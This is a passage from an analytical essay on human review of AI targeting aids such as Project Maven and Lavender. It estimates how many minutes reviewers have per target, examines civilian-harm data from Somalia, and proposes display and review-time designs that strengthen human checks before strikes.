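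Manson also describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first but later found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept". He could see little of why the machine had flagged the targets. That looks like automation bias, but a targeter might do the same after finding the system nearly always right. Manson does not say how many of the targets were wrong.

The number of people who review Maven's targets isn't public, so any estimate of the time they have depends on an assumption. Kahn and colleagues report that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven with 20 people and performed about as well as a targeting cell from the Iraq war that needed more than 2,000 support staff. Suppose 20 reviewers each work one 12-hour shift a day and spend all of it reviewing targets. Together they have 240 hours, or 14,400 minutes, a day.

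| Targets per day | One person reviews each target | Two people review each target |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 48 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 1,000 | 14.4 minutes | 7.2 minutes |
| 5,000 | 2.9 minutes | 1.4 minutes |

The row for 300 is closest to the average rate of US strikes on Iran. About 40 days into the war, when Hendrix (2026) interviewed Manson in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, US Central Command had announced hitting more than 12,000 targets, about 1,000 of them in the first 24 hours. Manson cautioned that AI was not necessarily the reason, since planners may well have prepared many of those targets long before. But Central Command has said that AI cut some steps from hours or days to seconds.

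At 2.9 minutes per target, a reviewer can read a short explanation. Even if reasons added 7.5 seconds to every target, as they did to correct rejections in Chan's experiment, 5,000 targets would take only about 10 more hours of work, less than one extra reviewer's shift. Acting on the doubt that an explanation raises, for instance by requesting another picture or calling a unit on the ground, takes more time. If every target needed 15 minutes of such checking, the force would need about 104 reviewers instead of 20.

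Accounts from Gaza describe much shorter reviews. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that marked people as suspected militants. Some of the officers recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, although they understood that about 10% of the identifications were wrong. At that speed, three people could review 5,000 targets in a day.

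The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to verify each target independently. Kahn and colleagues doubt the officers' accounts because of later reporting by the Washington Post.

Much depends on whether the 20 seconds was the whole review. A quick final approval might be defensible if another analyst had already spent hours building a file on the person. If nobody else had looked, it would be hard to argue that the force had done everything feasible, especially when the target was a man at home whom it could have watched for longer. Confirming that the target is male also can't reveal a mistaken identity. For that, the reviewer would need the evidence linking him to an armed group, and 20 seconds is enough to read perhaps one line of it.

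*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports testimony from a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026 of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She doubted that a person supervising several AI systems could notice a wrong recommendation and intervene in time, and cited decisions in Ukraine that had once taken hours and now took minutes.

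Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA warned that this compression can make it hard to tell whether anyone exercised real judgement before a strike. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, called for more training and wanted policymakers to ask how a system fails in a particular environment and whether people can audit its decisions afterwards. The witnesses gave arguments and examples but no measurements of how often reviewers miss mistakes. A force could partly address Klasing's concern by logging how long each target stayed on the screen and what the reviewer opened. An approval three seconds after the target appeared is good evidence that nobody checked it, but a reviewer could also wait three minutes without checking.

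### Civilian deaths in Somalia

The monitoring group Airwars looked for an effect of AI on civilian deaths. In November 2026, Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, compared US strikes in Somalia before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017. Bot Mutiny gives the figures:

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
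| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

If deaths per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the increase in strikes, and about 19 to the higher toll per strike. With so few strikes, the rise from 1 in 7 to 1 in 5 could be due to chance.

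The study does not isolate the effect of AI. Shortly before Maven arrived, the Trump administration had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities" and loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. These changes could account for the whole increase. Shabibi found no evidence that AI had reduced harm, which is a reasonable answer to people who claim that it did, but the figures don't show that AI caused more deaths.

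A better comparison would need to separate strikes that used AI from strikes that did not, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which ones did. In 2024, however, Central Command's chief technology officer told Bloomberg that Maven had helped to identify the targets of strikes in Iraq. The Pentagon later admitted that those strikes had killed one civilian, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student.

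A case that Shabibi describes shows how little an explanation of a detection can cover. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died and a third, named Barakat, lost an arm. He told the US broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim of harm. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but the commander could not have learned who was inside from the reasons for that detection, such as the vehicle's shape or heat.

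### Designs for operators with little time

Most people read about four words a second. An operator can read "Launcher, 0.87. May be a fuel tanker: look for hoses" in under three seconds, while a 100-word paragraph takes 25. A display can therefore start with one line and offer the picture, the source reports and the aid's known errors on request. The line should contain whatever is most likely to change the decision, which at Minab would have been the age of the picture.

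*The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024) tested five designs for alerts to people controlling drones, who had seven seconds to choose what to do. The researchers measured response time from the end of the alert, which makes sense for studying the choice but could mislead a buyer. For example, a three-second alert followed by a five-second response takes eight seconds in total. A fuller alert that lasts six seconds and gets a three-second response takes nine, even though the recorded response time is shorter. An armed force should measure from the start of the alert.

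More information doesn't always slow people down. Heat maps slowed the sonar operators, but none of the displays slowed the medical staff who made timed decisions about injured children. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) tested four versions of a system that helped pilots choose an airport to divert to. In a scenario without time pressure, decision times did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.66), but only about eight pilots used each version, so the researchers could have missed a large difference.

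The same experiment suggests that it matters *when* people get the information. In an emergency, pilots who received only a recommendation spent significant time verifying it. Many of those whose system had helped them plan during normal flight had already prepared to divert to Casablanca, so the system only had to confirm their plan. An intelligence officer could similarly brief analysts in the morning on where launchers are likely and where the fuel depots are. People who expect a launcher may see one that isn't there, as the crew of the *Vincennes* saw an F-14, so the briefing should also include what would count as evidence against a launcher.

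Another way to save time is to explain only the doubtful cases. Suppose 1,000 of the day's 5,000 targets are doubtful. If reviewers spend one minute on each of the other 4,000, they have 10.4 minutes left for each doubtful one.

This works badly if the aid's score alone decides which targets are doubtful. If 3% of the 4,000 "clear" targets are wrong, reviewers will spend only one minute on each of those 120 mistakes and see no explanation. The Minab school could have been among them, because nothing in its database entry signalled doubt. A safer rule would also count targets as doubtful if they had old evidence, conflicting reports, unfamiliar pictures, or a school or hospital nearby. Reviewers could then spend 10 minutes on each of 200 clear targets chosen at random. They would find about six of the mistakes, enough to warn the commander that targets marked "clear" could be wrong, and would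 still have 8.6 minutes for each doubtful target.

A display could also adjust to the operator. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020) proposes varying how much a system reveals according to the person's trust and workload. In its experiment, a robot reported on buildings at three levels of detail, and the most detailed level added seven thermal images. After 40 quick approvals in a row, a targeting display might show the source picture before accepting another. But it should not hide evidence when the operator seems busy, since the operator may need that evidence to verify the target.

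None of these designs gives reviewers more time, so a force may also have to limit how many targets it reviews. If it requires at least 10 minutes for each, 20 reviewers can handle 1,440 a day, and the other 3,560 of the 5,000 targets have to wait. Delay is risky when the target is a launcher that may move or fire, but often less so when it is a building. If 400 of the targets are mobile and get 5 minutes each, reviewers could spend 20 minutes on each of 620 buildings.

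Supporters of faster targeting can object that an enemy given a week's notice will empty those buildings, and that a quick campaign may kill fewer people than a long one. The UK's definition of "feasible" includes military considerations, so the law doesn't always require attackers to wait. But in this example, reviewers have only 2.9 minutes per target because the attacker chose to have 20 people review 5,000 targets. If some of those targets could safely have waited until the next day, it is hard to argue that a longer check was infeasible.

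A minimum review time also doesn't guarantee that anyone checks the target, because a tired reviewer can let ten minutes pass and then click "accept". The force would still have to test its reviewers, at their normal working pace, with targets it knows to be false.
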